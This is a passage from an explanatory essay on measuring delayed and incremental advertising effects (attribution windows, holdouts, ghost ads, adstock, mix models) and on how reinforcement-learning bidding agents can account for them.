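Here γ is the planning factor, γ_eval is the true one, and *R* is the largest possible reward in one step. *S* and *A* are the sets of situations and actions, Π is the set of policies that could look best, and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model of the environment. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the second term at least a hundred times larger. More data shrinks that term but doesn't change the first.

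*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) supports the same conclusion and finds that a short horizon may help most when the agent sees only part of its situation. An advertising agent is usually in that position because it can't see what its customers already own or plan to buy.

Learning to estimate the value of what comes after a time limit, as the hopping robot did, also has a noise problem. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that when a method builds each estimate on the next one, small errors accumulate, so the values for the earliest situations can be badly wrong.

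An experiment with web-browsing agents shows both the benefit of a short horizon and its limits. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes how researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, by having it imitate its own successful attempts at tasks on websites. They varied only the number of steps the model could take per attempt, and tested it on 427 tasks:

| Training limit | Tasks completed |
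|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% |

Training with the long limit made the model worse, because it drifted into aimless exploration. With the short limit, the model improved but learned to finish in fewer and fewer steps. Starting with a short limit and then extending it worked best. *Long-MDR* (2026) gives a similar reason for using this approach to train research agents: early on, extra steps mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

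### An estimator and an objective

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues distinguish the horizon an agent plans with from the horizon on which they judge it. The same distinction applies to attribution windows. A company can use two-week sales to estimate total sales from limited data, or it can make them the objective its agent tries to maximize. The case for short windows supports the first use.

How good an estimator is depends on the amount of data. Take again the effect that halves every week, which adds up to 2 in the end. A two-week window always misses 0.5 of that, while an eight-week window misses almost nothing but has twice the random error. The typical error in estimating the total effect is then:

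| Random error per week | Two-week window | Eight-week window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| 0.125 (16 times as many people) | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The two-week window gives a more accurate estimate when data are scarce, even though the true value includes later sales. With sixteen times as much data, the eight-week window is more accurate, and the two-week window's error can never fall below 0.5. A company that treats the short window as an estimator would therefore lengthen it as data accumulate. But if the agent's objective is two-week sales, its training gives it no reason to lengthen the window.

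More data can make decisions worse when the objective is wrong. The seven-day window wrongly ranks the reminder above the introduction. If 1,000 people saw each advertisement, chance would still put the introduction ahead about one time in fifteen, but with 10,000 people each, that would almost never happen. Similarly, in Chou's simulations, a company that judged changes by an imperfect proxy alone launched more of the changes that did nothing for the real goal when its experiments were larger. Chou recommends shifting weight to the real goal as experiments grow. For the Netflix data, clicks should get all the weight below about 2 million people per variant, 52% at 5 million and roughly 10% at 25 million.

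That remedy requires some measurement of the real goal, which Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues also had. They could choose a planning horizon by testing candidate policies on data they had set aside, scoring them with the full discount factor of 0.99. Their recorded runs were only ten steps long, but the same ten situations kept recurring, so they could calculate long-run results from the data. The mattress company can't run such a test with its seven-day log.

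Pooling experiments is a good way to reduce noise. According to Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025), an experiment that might once have cost upwards of $100,000 can now cost $5,000, and improved methods give conclusive results up to 50% more often. Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* explains that the newer method adds data from the advertiser's earlier campaigns to each experiment. Some of the cheaper results are weak, however, because Google reports a result once it is more than 50% certain that the advertising raised conversions. Using earlier data also pulls the estimate for an unusual campaign towards the results of those earlier campaigns. Lewis and Rao expected pooling to show a firm's average return on advertising but to help much less in judging any one campaign.

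Pooling can also make long windows more practical. If weekly noise is constant and independent, an estimate over 26 weeks has 3.6 times the random error of one over two weeks, and averaging 13 similar campaigns brings the error back down to the two-week level. But the company would have to follow all 13 for the full six months. If it averaged a thousand two-week experiments, it would know the two-week effect very precisely but have no record of later sales.

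## The case for counting only what the action caused

A seven-day log leaves out late sales, but it also includes sales that would have happened without any advertising, and a longer window would include more of them. Advocates of incrementality consider this second error more serious because an agent can exploit it. An agent scored on the number of credited sales can do well by finding people who are about to buy and showing them an advertisement first.

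Last-click attribution gives too much credit to advertisements close to a purchase because a click is partly a sign that the person already wanted to buy. Someone who searches for a mattress brand by name, clicks the company's advertisement and places an order had probably decided to buy before the advertisement appeared. Platforms strengthen this link by steering advertisements toward likely buyers. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) explains that the outcome of Facebook's auction for each advertising slot usually depends on the platform's estimate of how likely the person is to click or convert, as well as on the advertiser's bid.

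The earlier comparison of the reminder and the introduction assumed that the advertisements caused every purchase. Suppose instead that some people in each audience would have bought anyway:

| | Reminder | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Buy within seven days | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Would have done so without the advertisement | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| **Caused within seven days** | **0.5 points** | **2.2 points** |
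| Buy eventually | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Would have done so without the advertisement | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| **Caused in the long run** | **0.4 points** | **5.0 points** |

The seven-day log favors the reminder, but subtracting the purchases that would have happened anyway reverses the order. The reminder's effect then shrinks over time, because a few of its buyers would have bought later without it. (Whether advertising adds purchases or only brings them forward is one of the questions that Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, put to 432 experiments at Google.)

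With a seven-day holdout, the company would pick the right advertisement here but miss 56% of the introduction's effect. If an advertisement has to cause three sales per hundred people to pay for itself, the company would drop the introduction after a week, even though it is well worth its cost. If only 0.4 of the introduction's 5.0 points arrived in the first week, the reminder would wrongly appear more effective.

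### How a holdout works

The company chooses an audience, and the platform randomly assigns each person in it to a test group or a holdout. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average, including in the share of people who were about to buy. The platform then runs the campaign as usual for the test group and withholds it from the holdout. After a set time, the company compares the two groups' conversion rates, counting conversions whether or not the person clicked an ad. In the Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues studied, the median campaign lasted 30 days and the median holdout was 10% of the audience.

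Many people in the test group never see the advertisement, because they don't visit the platform or another advertiser wins the auction. Suppose each group has 100,000 people and the advertisement reaches 20,000 of the test group. Even without the advertisement, 4% of those 20,000 would have bought, compared with 2% of the other 80,000. With the advertisement, 5% of the 20,000 buy.

Within the test group, 5% of the people who saw the advertisement bought a mattress and 2% of the others did, which makes the effect look like three percentage points when it is really one. Comparing the whole groups gives the right answer. The test group bought 2,600 mattresses and the holdout bought 2,400, so the advertisement caused 200 sales. But most of those purchases came from people the advertisement would not have reached, and chance variation in their buying raises the typical error of the result to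 about 70 sales. If the company could compare only the 20,000 people who saw the advertisement with the 20,000 in the holdout who would have seen it, the typical error would fall to about 41.

Advertisers used to show the holdout group an unrelated ad, often for a charity, to identify which of its members would have seen the real one. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern platforms, using the example of a luxury shoe brand and a charity that rescues sea turtles. The platform learns who responds to each ad and shows the shoe ad to people who like fashion and the charity ad to people who like nature, so the two groups no longer match.

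With ghost ads, people in the holdout see whatever would have run if the company had not been advertising. The platform also runs a simulated auction that includes the company's ad, and it records a "ghost ad" each time that ad would have won. Some of the ads people in the holdout see instead come from competitors, as they would if the company stopped advertising, so the comparison also captures any customers whom the company's ad keeps from going elsewhere.

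Google needed a variant for its display network, because a website can refuse an advertisement that has won the auction, and for the holdout the platform would never find out. It runs the simulated auction for both groups before the real one, and compares the people for whom the advertisement won the simulation:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{test}} - \bar{y}_{\text{holdout}}}{\text{share of the test group's predicted viewers who saw the advertisement}}$$

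Here *ȳ* is the average outcome among these predicted viewers. Only a person's first ghost ad is a reliable marker, because after that the platform reacts to what people do, and someone who clicked may see more ads than a counterpart in the holdout.

Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer tried the method on a two-week campaign by an online sporting-goods retailer, which advertised to people who had recently looked at products on its website. Of the 566,377 people with ghost ads, 30% were in the holdout. The campaign raised site visits by 17.2% and sales by 10.8%. These ads resemble the mattress company's reminder, so the result is good evidence that reminders can cause sales. It also implies that customers would have spent about 90% of the money without the ads. The retailer's budget was only $30,500. To reach the same precision by comparing whole groups, the experiment would have had to be roughly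 six to sixteen times as large, depending on the outcome measured.

### Experiments at eBay and Facebook

Experiments at eBay showed that much of its search advertising caused few or no sales. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that eBay stopped buying advertisements shown to people who searched for "eBay" on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, while continuing to buy them on Google. It kept 99.5% of the traffic because people clicked the free link to eBay instead. Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from these advertisements, although last-click attribution would have credited them with every sale that followed a click.

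The company then stopped its other search advertisements on Google for 60 days in about 30% of the 210 US media markets and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, whose buying the advertisements did not change, and the average return was −63%. A conventional analysis of spending and sales, without the experiment, put the return at well over 1,000%.

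The sixty-day window could also make the experiment understate the value of reaching new customers, since someone who arrives through an advertisement may keep buying for years. There is much less reason to expect a late benefit from advertising to regular eBay shoppers.

Companies that can't run an experiment often try to correct statistically for who sees an advertisement. To test such corrections, Gordon and colleagues took 663 large Facebook experiments, set the holdouts aside and tried to recover each campaign's effect from the test group alone. One method, matching, compares people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't but had a similar predicted chance of seeing it. The other, double machine learning, also predicts who will convert, and looks for a link between seeing the advertisement and converting that the two predictions don't explain. Both used more than 5,000 pieces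 of information about each user. The median increases in conversions were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The corrections usually improved on a raw comparison of people who did and didn't see the advertisement. For final steps, double machine learning reduced the error in 79% of cases, but it removed at least four fifths of the error in only 31%. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether somebody sees an advertisement depends on rival bids and the platform's estimates at the time, and platforms typically don't keep records of these. The corrections did worse for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the company, and the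 reminder goes to such people.

Models that divide credit among several advertisements can also fail to measure what the advertisements caused. *A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution* (Shender, Amini and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google model in which each advertisement raises a person's rate of buying and the effect then fades. The model treats people who haven't bought yet as unfinished cases, not as failures. But Shender and colleagues note that it can estimate what the advertisements caused only if it is trained on data from randomized experiments.

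### Calibrating attribution with past experiments

Last-click data are easy to collect but biased, and experiments can measure the bias. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) used this idea in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* to estimate the effects of campaigns that had no holdout. They trained a model on 2,226 results from experiments at Meta, each giving the effect of one campaign on one outcome. The model predicts conversions caused per dollar from information that every campaign has, such as its settings, total conversions and last-click conversions.

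The predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On campaigns outside its training data, the model scored 0.88. Raw seven-day last-click counts, used as predictions, scored 0.19. These counts overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.33 overall, 1.2 in e-commerce and 2.0 in travel. In retail and travel, they were worse than guessing the average.

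The last-click count was still the model's most useful input. Adding it to a model that already included a campaign's settings and total conversions raised R² from 0.46 to 0.85. Campaigns with many last-click conversions per dollar generally did cause many conversions, and the model learned how much to reduce the count in each case. This may not hold for search advertising. People scrolling through Facebook are not usually looking for a product, so a click there is better evidence of the advertisement's effect than a click on a search result is.

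Gordon and colleagues also asked how often an advertiser would decide differently with the experiment's result. Suppose the advertiser considers a campaign successful if it beats the median for its industry and type of outcome. For outcomes such as purchases, last-click counts lead to the wrong verdict about 19% of the time and the model about 12%. Most of the last-click errors are unsuccessful campaigns judged successful.

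The model needs many experiments, and they have to resemble the campaigns it will be used on. R² was 0.37 with 50 experiments to train on and reached 0.72 only with 400. Accuracy fell to 0.72 for advertisers not in the training data. A model trained only on 2019 campaigns scored 0.60 on those from 2020, compared with 0.81 for one trained on the same number of 2020 campaigns. The headline score may also be slightly too high, because Gordon and colleagues' data didn't let them measure the inputs and the effects on separate groups of people. They expect little distortion, since each experiment included millions of people.

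Amazon uses a version of this method to calibrate the credit it gives to individual advertisements, and Meta independently developed a similar one for its "incremental" setting. An agent could learn from this calibrated credit without a new experiment for every campaign. But the median experiment in this collection ran for only 28 days, so the credit still leaves out most late sales.

### Baselines and shared credit for agents

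Reinforcement learning has its own way of subtracting what would have happened otherwise. Many methods take the value of a situation as a baseline and subtract it from the return after an action. The difference is the action's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action's advantage is *Q* − *V*, where *Q* is the expected return after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is the expected return under the agent's usual mix of actions. Suppose an agent shows a reminder to a random half of its audience and counts all purchases in the next seven days. If 4.5% of people who get the reminder buy and 4% of the others do, the average is 4.25%, so showing the reminder has an advantage of +0.25 points and withholding it has an advantage of −0.25. A holdout would find the same 0.5-point gap, because the people who don't get the reminder serve as a control group.

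The baseline doesn't help if the reward leaves out purchases by people who didn't see the reminder. With last-click sales as the reward, withholding the reminder always earns zero, even though 4% of people who don't see it buy. If every buyer who saw the reminder clicked it, showing it would earn 4.5 points more than withholding it, nine times its real effect.

Credit is harder to assign when several actions contribute to one outcome. For teams of agents, researchers use difference rewards, which give each agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. Suppose a shopper has a 2% chance of buying without advertising and a 6% chance after seeing a video advertisement, a search advertisement or both. If the shopper sees both, removing either one leaves the chance at 6%, so each gets a difference reward of zero,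 although together they raised the chance by four percentage points.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging an action's contribution over every order in which the actions could have joined. Each advertisement adds four points if it comes first and none if it comes second, so each gets two. For *T* actions, the credit for action *t* is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

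where *Z* runs over all sets of the other actions and *f* is the effect of a set of actions together. The credits always add up to the joint effect, but they are a poor guide to what to buy next. A company that already shows the video would gain nothing from the search advertisement, despite its two points of credit. The difference reward answers that question correctly.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the formula to a single agent by treating each of its actions as a team member. The method replays a recorded episode with some actions replaced by ones the agent might ordinarily have taken. It keeps the original chance events wherever the replay matches the recording and draws new ones where it differs.

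Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent whose first choice leads to one of two paths. On one path the last action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0, and on the other a coin toss does. Their method gives no credit to the last action before a lucky toss, even though the reward came straight after it. It also gives the first choice more credit when that choice leads to the path where skill matters. They prove that learning from these credits leads to the same best policy as learning from the original rewards. In tests in small artificial environments, the method needed fewer attempts to learn than the earlier methods they tried, several of which assign credit in hindsight.

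The method needs a simulator or some other way to play out the changed episode, and an advertiser can't rerun a customer's month. Like other rules for dividing credit, it can't credit an action for a sale that comes after the episode ends.

### Bidding for added conversions

Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues, in *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards*, make incrementality the reward itself. Following a proposal by Lewis and Wong, they design an agent that bids for advertising slots according to how many conversions each advertisement would add. An episode is one customer, whom the agent typically has about 50 chances to reach. An advertisement shown at step *h* raises the customer's rate of conversion at a later time τ by

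$$d_h(\tau) = \beta_h(\ell)\,\lambda_h\,e^{-\lambda_h(\tau-h)}$$

Here β is the total number of conversions the advertisement is expected to add, λ is how fast its effect fades, and ℓ is the number of steps since the customer last saw one of the company's advertisements. If a conversion is worth $200 and β is 0.02, the advertisement is worth $4. If the customer saw the same advertisement a moment ago, β might be 0.005, and the repeat would be worth only $1. Winning one slot changes the value of the next, so the agent has to plan ahead.

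The agent sees when conversions happen but not which advertisement caused them. It uses the timing of conversions to estimate how fast each advertisement's effect fades, and then how large that effect is. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that the agent's total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of customers, so its average regret per customer shrinks towards zero.

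Because β covers the whole effect, the agent also counts conversions it expects after the episode ends. This is an advantage over rewarding it for recorded sales, but it depends on knowing the general shape of the curve. If the introduction's effect faded quickly at first and then continued weakly for months, an agent that assumed steady exponential fading would miss much of it. The model also has no term for people who buy without seeing any advertisement. An advertiser would need to add one and estimate it from customers who saw no advertisements, which again requires something like a holdout.

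### What a holdout costs

The usual objection to holdouts is that they lose sales. Suppose the mattress company wants to show the introduction to a million people and holds out 10% of them. If it never advertises to those 100,000 people, it loses 5,000 sales in the long run, though it also saves the cost of reaching them. The same holdout for the reminder would lose only 400. Holdouts therefore lose the most sales when they test the most effective advertisements, and companies often don't know which advertisements those are until they have run a holdout.

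The company gives up less with a short holdout, because it can advertise to the held-out group as soon as the test ends. To measure sales over six months, it would have to withhold the introduction for the whole six months.

Ghost ads remove some of the direct cost. If the sporting-goods retailer had bought space to show charity advertisements to its 30% holdout, the experiment would have cost 43% more. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the retailer could have shown its advertisements to 30% of people and held out 70%, with the same precision and less than half the advertising budget. That design suits a trial before a larger campaign, since a bigger holdout gives up more sales while it lasts. But ghost ads require a good deal of engineering by the platform. Google had spent three years building its system when Johnson and colleagues described it.

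Spillover, where showing an advertisement to one person affects what another person buys, can bias a holdout comparison. If someone in the test group sees the mattress advertisement and recommends the mattress to a friend in the holdout, the friend's purchase makes the advertisement look less effective than it was. Gordon and colleagues expect little of this on Facebook but acknowledge that an experiment can't rule it out in general. Assigning whole regions, as eBay did, keeps most friends and neighbors in the same group, but comparing 210 markets gives a much noisier result than comparing millions of individuals.

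A company's own campaigns can interfere with each other too. When the platform withholds one advertisement from the holdout group, another from the same company may take its place, so the experiment measures only the difference between the two advertisements' effects. These problems are likely to get worse the longer the comparison runs, because people have more time to talk to each other and see other advertisements.

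A long comparison also requires keeping track of who is in which group. Facebook can do this through people's accounts, but the ghost-ad experiment relied on cookies, small files that identify a web browser. Someone who deletes a cookie drops out of the data and may come back in the other group, which makes the measured effect too small. The median cookie in that experiment was about three and a half months old. This wasn't a serious problem in a two-week test, but over six months the mattress company could lose track of many of the people whose late purchases it wanted to count.

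## The case for modelling carryover with adstock

Marketing modellers estimate carryover from the weekly records of advertising spending and sales that most companies already keep, instead of running a long holdout. They usually assume that an advertisement's effect fades by a constant fraction each period. If they can estimate that fraction, they can calculate the sales that a short window leaves out.

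### A running total that fades

PPC Land traces the mathematics to the economist Leendert Koyck, who in 1954 used it to study investment. In a Koyck model, the weights on past periods shrink geometrically, so one parameter determines how long an effect lasts. In 1962 Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow treated advertising as an investment in goodwill, a stock that raises demand and depreciates over time. *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand* (Grabowski, 1977) lists reasons why advertising might have lasting effects. For example, consumers may need repeated exposure before they change their habits, and many people who see an advertisement aren't in the market at the time. Simon Broadbent, of the advertising agency Leo Burnett, coined the word "adstock" in 1979.

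Adstock is a running total of past advertising:

$$A(t) = x(t) + \delta A(t-1)$$

Here *x* is the advertising in period *t*, *A* is the stock, and δ is the fraction of the stock that survives from one period to the next. If a company spends $100 once and δ is 0.7, the stock is 100 in the first period, 70 in the second and 49 in the third. If each unit of stock brings in β sales per period, one unit of advertising eventually brings in

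$$\beta\,(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\beta}{1-\delta}$$

The first *m* periods account for a share 1 − δ^*m* of this total.

With δ at 0.77 per day, the total effect is about 4.3 times the first day's, and a seven-day window captures 84% of it. With δ at 0.9 per week, the total is ten times the first week's effect. A one-week window then captures 10%, a four-week window captures 34%, and capturing 90% takes 22 weeks. The two values of δ look similar, but 0.77 per day is equivalent to 0.16 per week.

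A company can use this share to scale up the result of a short holdout. If the company knew that 56% of the introduction's effect survives from each week to the next, it would know that a seven-day holdout catches 44% of the total. Dividing the holdout's 2.2 extra sales per hundred people by 0.44 gives the long-run figure of 5.0.

Some advertisements take time to work. For these, *Bayesian Methods for Media Mix Modeling with Carryover and Shape Effects* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposes weighting advertising from *l* weeks ago by α to the power (*l* − θ)², so that the effect builds up, peaks after θ weeks and fades.

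### Estimating the decay rate from spending and sales

A marketing mix model is a regression that explains a company's total sales by its advertising in each channel and by other influences. A typical version, close to the one that Jin and colleagues use, is

$$\text{sales}_t = b + \sum_k \beta_k\, f(A_{k,t}) + \sum_c \gamma_c z_{c,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *b* is baseline sales, *A* is the adstock of channel *k*, and *f* is a curve that flattens as advertising increases, because the hundredth advertisement adds less to sales than the first. The *z* terms are other influences, such as price and season, and ε is noise.

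Fry, Broadbent and Dixon (1999), in *Estimating Advertising Half-life and the Data Interval Bias*, describe how practitioners find δ. They start with a list of plausible half-lives, a half-life being the time in which half of the total effect arrives:

$$\text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \delta}$$

For each half-life, analysts calculate δ, build the adstock series and run the regression, then keep the half-life whose series best fits sales. Two weeks after a company ends a month of heavy advertising, 4% of the extra sales remain if δ is 0.2 per week, compared with 81% if δ is 0.9.

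Because the model uses total sales, it needs no record of who saw or clicked an advertisement, and it can detect effects that cross from one channel to another. *Driving Online and Offline Sales* (Dinner, van Heerde and Neslin, 2014) applied a model of this kind to an upscale clothing retailer. It found that much of the value of the retailer's online advertising, especially search advertising, came from sales in shops, which a report based on online conversions would have left out.

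The main limitation is the amount of data. Three years of weekly records provide only 156 observations, and the model must estimate at least three numbers per channel from them. Jin and colleagues therefore use Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior, the modeller's initial judgement of which values are plausible. Their simulations recovered the true effects well from large datasets, but in small ones the prior strongly influenced the estimates and could bias them.

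Mix models also have a window. In Meridian, Google's free software for mix models, the user chooses a maximum lag, after which an advertisement has no effect in the model. Google's *Set the max_lag parameter* recommends 2 to 10 periods for geometric decay, partly because there is often too little data to estimate longer lags precisely. If the periods are weeks and δ is 0.9, a maximum lag of ten weeks excludes the 31% of the effect that comes later.

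### Spending that follows demand

Companies advertise more when they expect to sell more, so a mix model can credit advertising for sales caused by high demand. *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend* (Heusch, 2026) simulates an online retailer to study this problem, with a known δ for each channel. The retailer raises its budgets after a good quarter and spends more in the three weeks before a promotion. It runs television campaigns at fixed times, including just before Christmas. An automated bidding system also raises spending on product-listing search ads after a week of strong sales.

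In *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026), Heusch fitted a standard mix model to this retailer's data. For the product listings, the model estimated a δ of 0.50 per week and a return of €10.66 of sales per euro spent, while the true values were 0.20 and €4.20. Spending that rises before a promotion probably contributes to the error in δ, because the promotion's jump in sales a week or two later looks like carryover from the advertising.

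Better records of demand would not have fixed this. Heusch also gave the model the true season, prices, promotions and consumer sentiment, which no real analyst could have, and it still estimated a return of €8.45. One reason is that the bidding system reacts to random changes in sales as well as predictable ones. An AI agent that raises its bids after a good week would create the same problem in its own data.

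Heusch proposes switching the advertisements off in randomly chosen regions for four weeks, switching them back on, and tracking the gap in sales between the two groups of regions throughout. Demand affects both groups equally, so it cancels out. The more slowly the gap opens and closes, the higher δ is. Four simulated tests gave a δ of 0.19 and a return of €4.14. But Heusch generated the sales with the same decay curve that the method assumes, so the result shows that experiments can recover δ when the curve is right, not that real advertising follows the curve.

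### Trends and coarse records

Slow changes in demand can also look like carryover. Subtracting δ times last week's sales from this week's removes the long tail of past advertising from a simple adstock model, without the curve *f* or other influences, and leaves

$$S_t = (1-\delta)\,b + \delta S_{t-1} + \beta x_t + \text{noise}$$

In this form, which is Koyck's, δ is the coefficient on the previous week's sales. But sales also persist because customers have habits, seasons last for months and a brand may be gaining popularity for other reasons. Unless the model accounts for these, it may attribute the persistence they cause to advertising and overestimate how long its effect lasts. Random noise can make the model underestimate it. When Fry and colleagues estimated this equation on simulated data with a true half-life of 12 weeks, the average estimate was 3.8 weeks with little noise and about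 half a week with a lot.

*Your MMM is Broken* (Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina, 2024) describes a related confusion. Suppose a company doubles its advertising in November and each dollar brings in fewer sales. The audience may have seen enough advertisements, or advertising may work less well in November. In the first case the company should spend less at a time, and in the second it should move money to other months, but ordinary sales data often fit both explanations. According to PPC Land, the confusion in the paper's simulations increased with carryover and reached 99% in one set of cases where δ was 0.8. The paper recommends experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

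Grouping data into long intervals makes advertising's effects seem to last longer than they do. Suppose an advertisement runs on January 31 and all its sales come within a week. In monthly records, January's advertising seems to produce February's sales. Darral Clarke identified this data-interval bias in 1976. *Temporal Aggregation, the Data Interval Bias, and Empirical Estimation of Bimonthly Relations* (Bass and Leone, 1983) recounts that Clarke reviewed earlier research and concluded that studies with annual data had overestimated how long advertising's effects last. Grabowski's estimates for cigarettes, soft drinks and other industries, published a year after Clarke's review, also used annual data.

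Fry and colleagues measured the bias by simulating daily sales with a known half-life and adding them up into longer periods. With four-weekly records of both sales and advertising, a true half-life of one week was estimated at 2.6 weeks, and one of 24 weeks at about 27. The bias is most serious for short effects. By their conversion, an estimate of six weeks corresponds to a true half-life of about 3.8 weeks if the data are four-weekly, and less than one week if they are two-monthly. Daily advertising records almost eliminated the bias, even when the sales figures were four-weekly. *Optimal Data Interval for Estimating Advertising Response* also argues that finer data do no harm, disputing an earlier belief that very detailed records create their own bias.

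Published half-lives still differ widely. After correcting earlier studies for the bias, Leone (1995), in *Generalizing What Is Known About Temporal Aggregation and Advertising Carryover*, put the typical duration of advertising's effect at six to nine months, which Fry and colleagues translate into half-lives of 7 to 12 weeks. *Advertising Empirical Generalizations* (2009) gives three to four weeks as typical. PPC Land reports that practitioners use two to five weeks, with an average of 2.5 for everyday consumer goods. The differences matter a good deal for a short window:

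| Half-life | δ per week | Caught in one week | Caught in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks | 0.76 | 24% | 67% |
| 3.5 weeks | 0.82 | 18% | 55% |
| 7 weeks | 0.91 | 9% | 33% |
| 12 weeks | 0.94 | 6% | 21% |

### Binet and Field on brand advertising

The best-known argument for investing in slow effects comes from *The Long and the Short of It* (2013), in which the British advertising researchers Les Binet and Peter Field analyze nearly a thousand campaigns entered for the effectiveness awards of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a British trade body. They argue that performance advertising brings quick sales from people who are ready to buy, but its effect soon fades and the company has to pay for it again. Brand advertising reaches people long before they buy and shapes how they feel about the product. Its effect in any week is small but fades slowly, so each campaign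 builds on the last. A strong brand also lets a company charge higher prices and makes its performance advertising work better. A company that judges all its advertising by immediate sales will therefore cut the spending that its future sales depend on. Binet and Field recommend putting about 60% of the budget into brand advertising and 40% into performance advertising, though their later work varies the split by type of business.

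Adstock shows how this could happen. Suppose a company can spend the same amount every week on either performance or brand advertising. A week of performance advertising brings in 10 sales that week, with δ at 0.2, and a week of brand advertising brings in 2, with δ at 0.9. Once carryover is included, the totals are 12.5 and 20. But brand advertising doesn't overtake performance advertising in weekly sales until the tenth week, or in total sales until the 21st. A company that compared total sales after a quarter would wrongly choose performance advertising.

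The usual objection is that the evidence comes from award entries. Agencies tend to enter their successful campaigns, so the entries can't show how often brand campaigns fail. Binet and Field compare the entries with each other, but this corrects for the bias only if agencies select brand and performance campaigns in the same way. If they enter performance campaigns after one good quarter but brand campaigns only after years of growth, the brand campaigns will look better than the ones companies usually run. The campaigns also weren't randomly assigned, and a company that is already growing may find it easier to pay for brand advertising. The entries are good evidence that some brand campaigns have large late effects, but weak evidence for a 60/40 split.

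The mix models companies commonly use may not settle the question either. Broadbent and Fry, in *Adstock Modelling for the Long Term*, describe adstock with a short half-life as a well-established way to represent effects that last a few weeks. They associate half-lives above 13 weeks with medium- and long-term effects. Those are the effects Binet and Field care about, and the ones that most resemble slow trends.

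### Giving an agent the stock

An agent can learn the later value of an early action if it observes the stock of past advertising as part of its situation. Suppose that each dollar of stock brings in 15 cents of profit a week, before the cost of the advertising, and δ is 0.9. A dollar of advertising eventually earns $1.50, but an agent scored on one week alone would see a loss of 85 cents. If the agent observes the stock, it can learn that weeks with an extra dollar of stock bring in 15 cents more, and that 90 cents of that dollar is still there the following week. The value *v* of a dollar of stock then satisfies

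$$v = \beta + \gamma\delta v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\delta}$$

where β is the weekly profit per dollar of stock and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 per week, *v* is $1.38, so the advertising is worth buying.

The agent can learn this from weeks that begin with different amounts of adstock, so it doesn't need a six-month episode. The hopping robot similarly learned from short episodes what happens after a time limit. When advertising from three months ago causes sales this week, the agent can link those sales to the adstock it observes.

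For this to work, the reward has to include all of the week's sales. If it counts only purchases within seven days of a click, sales from older adstock add nothing to the reward, and observing the adstock doesn't help. The adstock also has to vary for reasons other than demand. An agent that always spends more before busy periods would learn that high adstock is valuable even if its advertisements did nothing, so it needs to vary some of its spending at random.

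### Learning to bid with delayed and cumulative effects

*Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (Cheng, Zhao and Xu, 2025) introduces a bidding agent that learns how the effects of ads last and build up. It extends the incrementality bidder of Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues, which assumed that effects fade exponentially and are the same for every customer. In the newer model, effects can differ between customers, and some purchases would have happened without advertising.

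Each customer is again one episode, here with *H* rounds of bidding. The agent doesn't keep an adstock total. It tracks the number of rounds since the customer last saw an advertisement, *s*₁, and the gap between the last two, *s*₂. For a customer with characteristics *x* who has seen at least one advertisement, the expected number of conversions in a round is

$$\mu = \begin{cases} x^\top\theta_{s_1} & \text{if the agent shows an advertisement} \\ d_{s_1}\, x^\top\theta_{s_2} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

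Here θ is the immediate effect, which depends on how recently the customer saw the previous advertisement, so the model can represent both reinforcement and fatigue. The delay factor *d* scales this effect after *s*₁ rounds. The agent estimates a separate *d* for each delay, so it doesn't have to assume geometric decay, and the effect can peak late if a factor is above 1.

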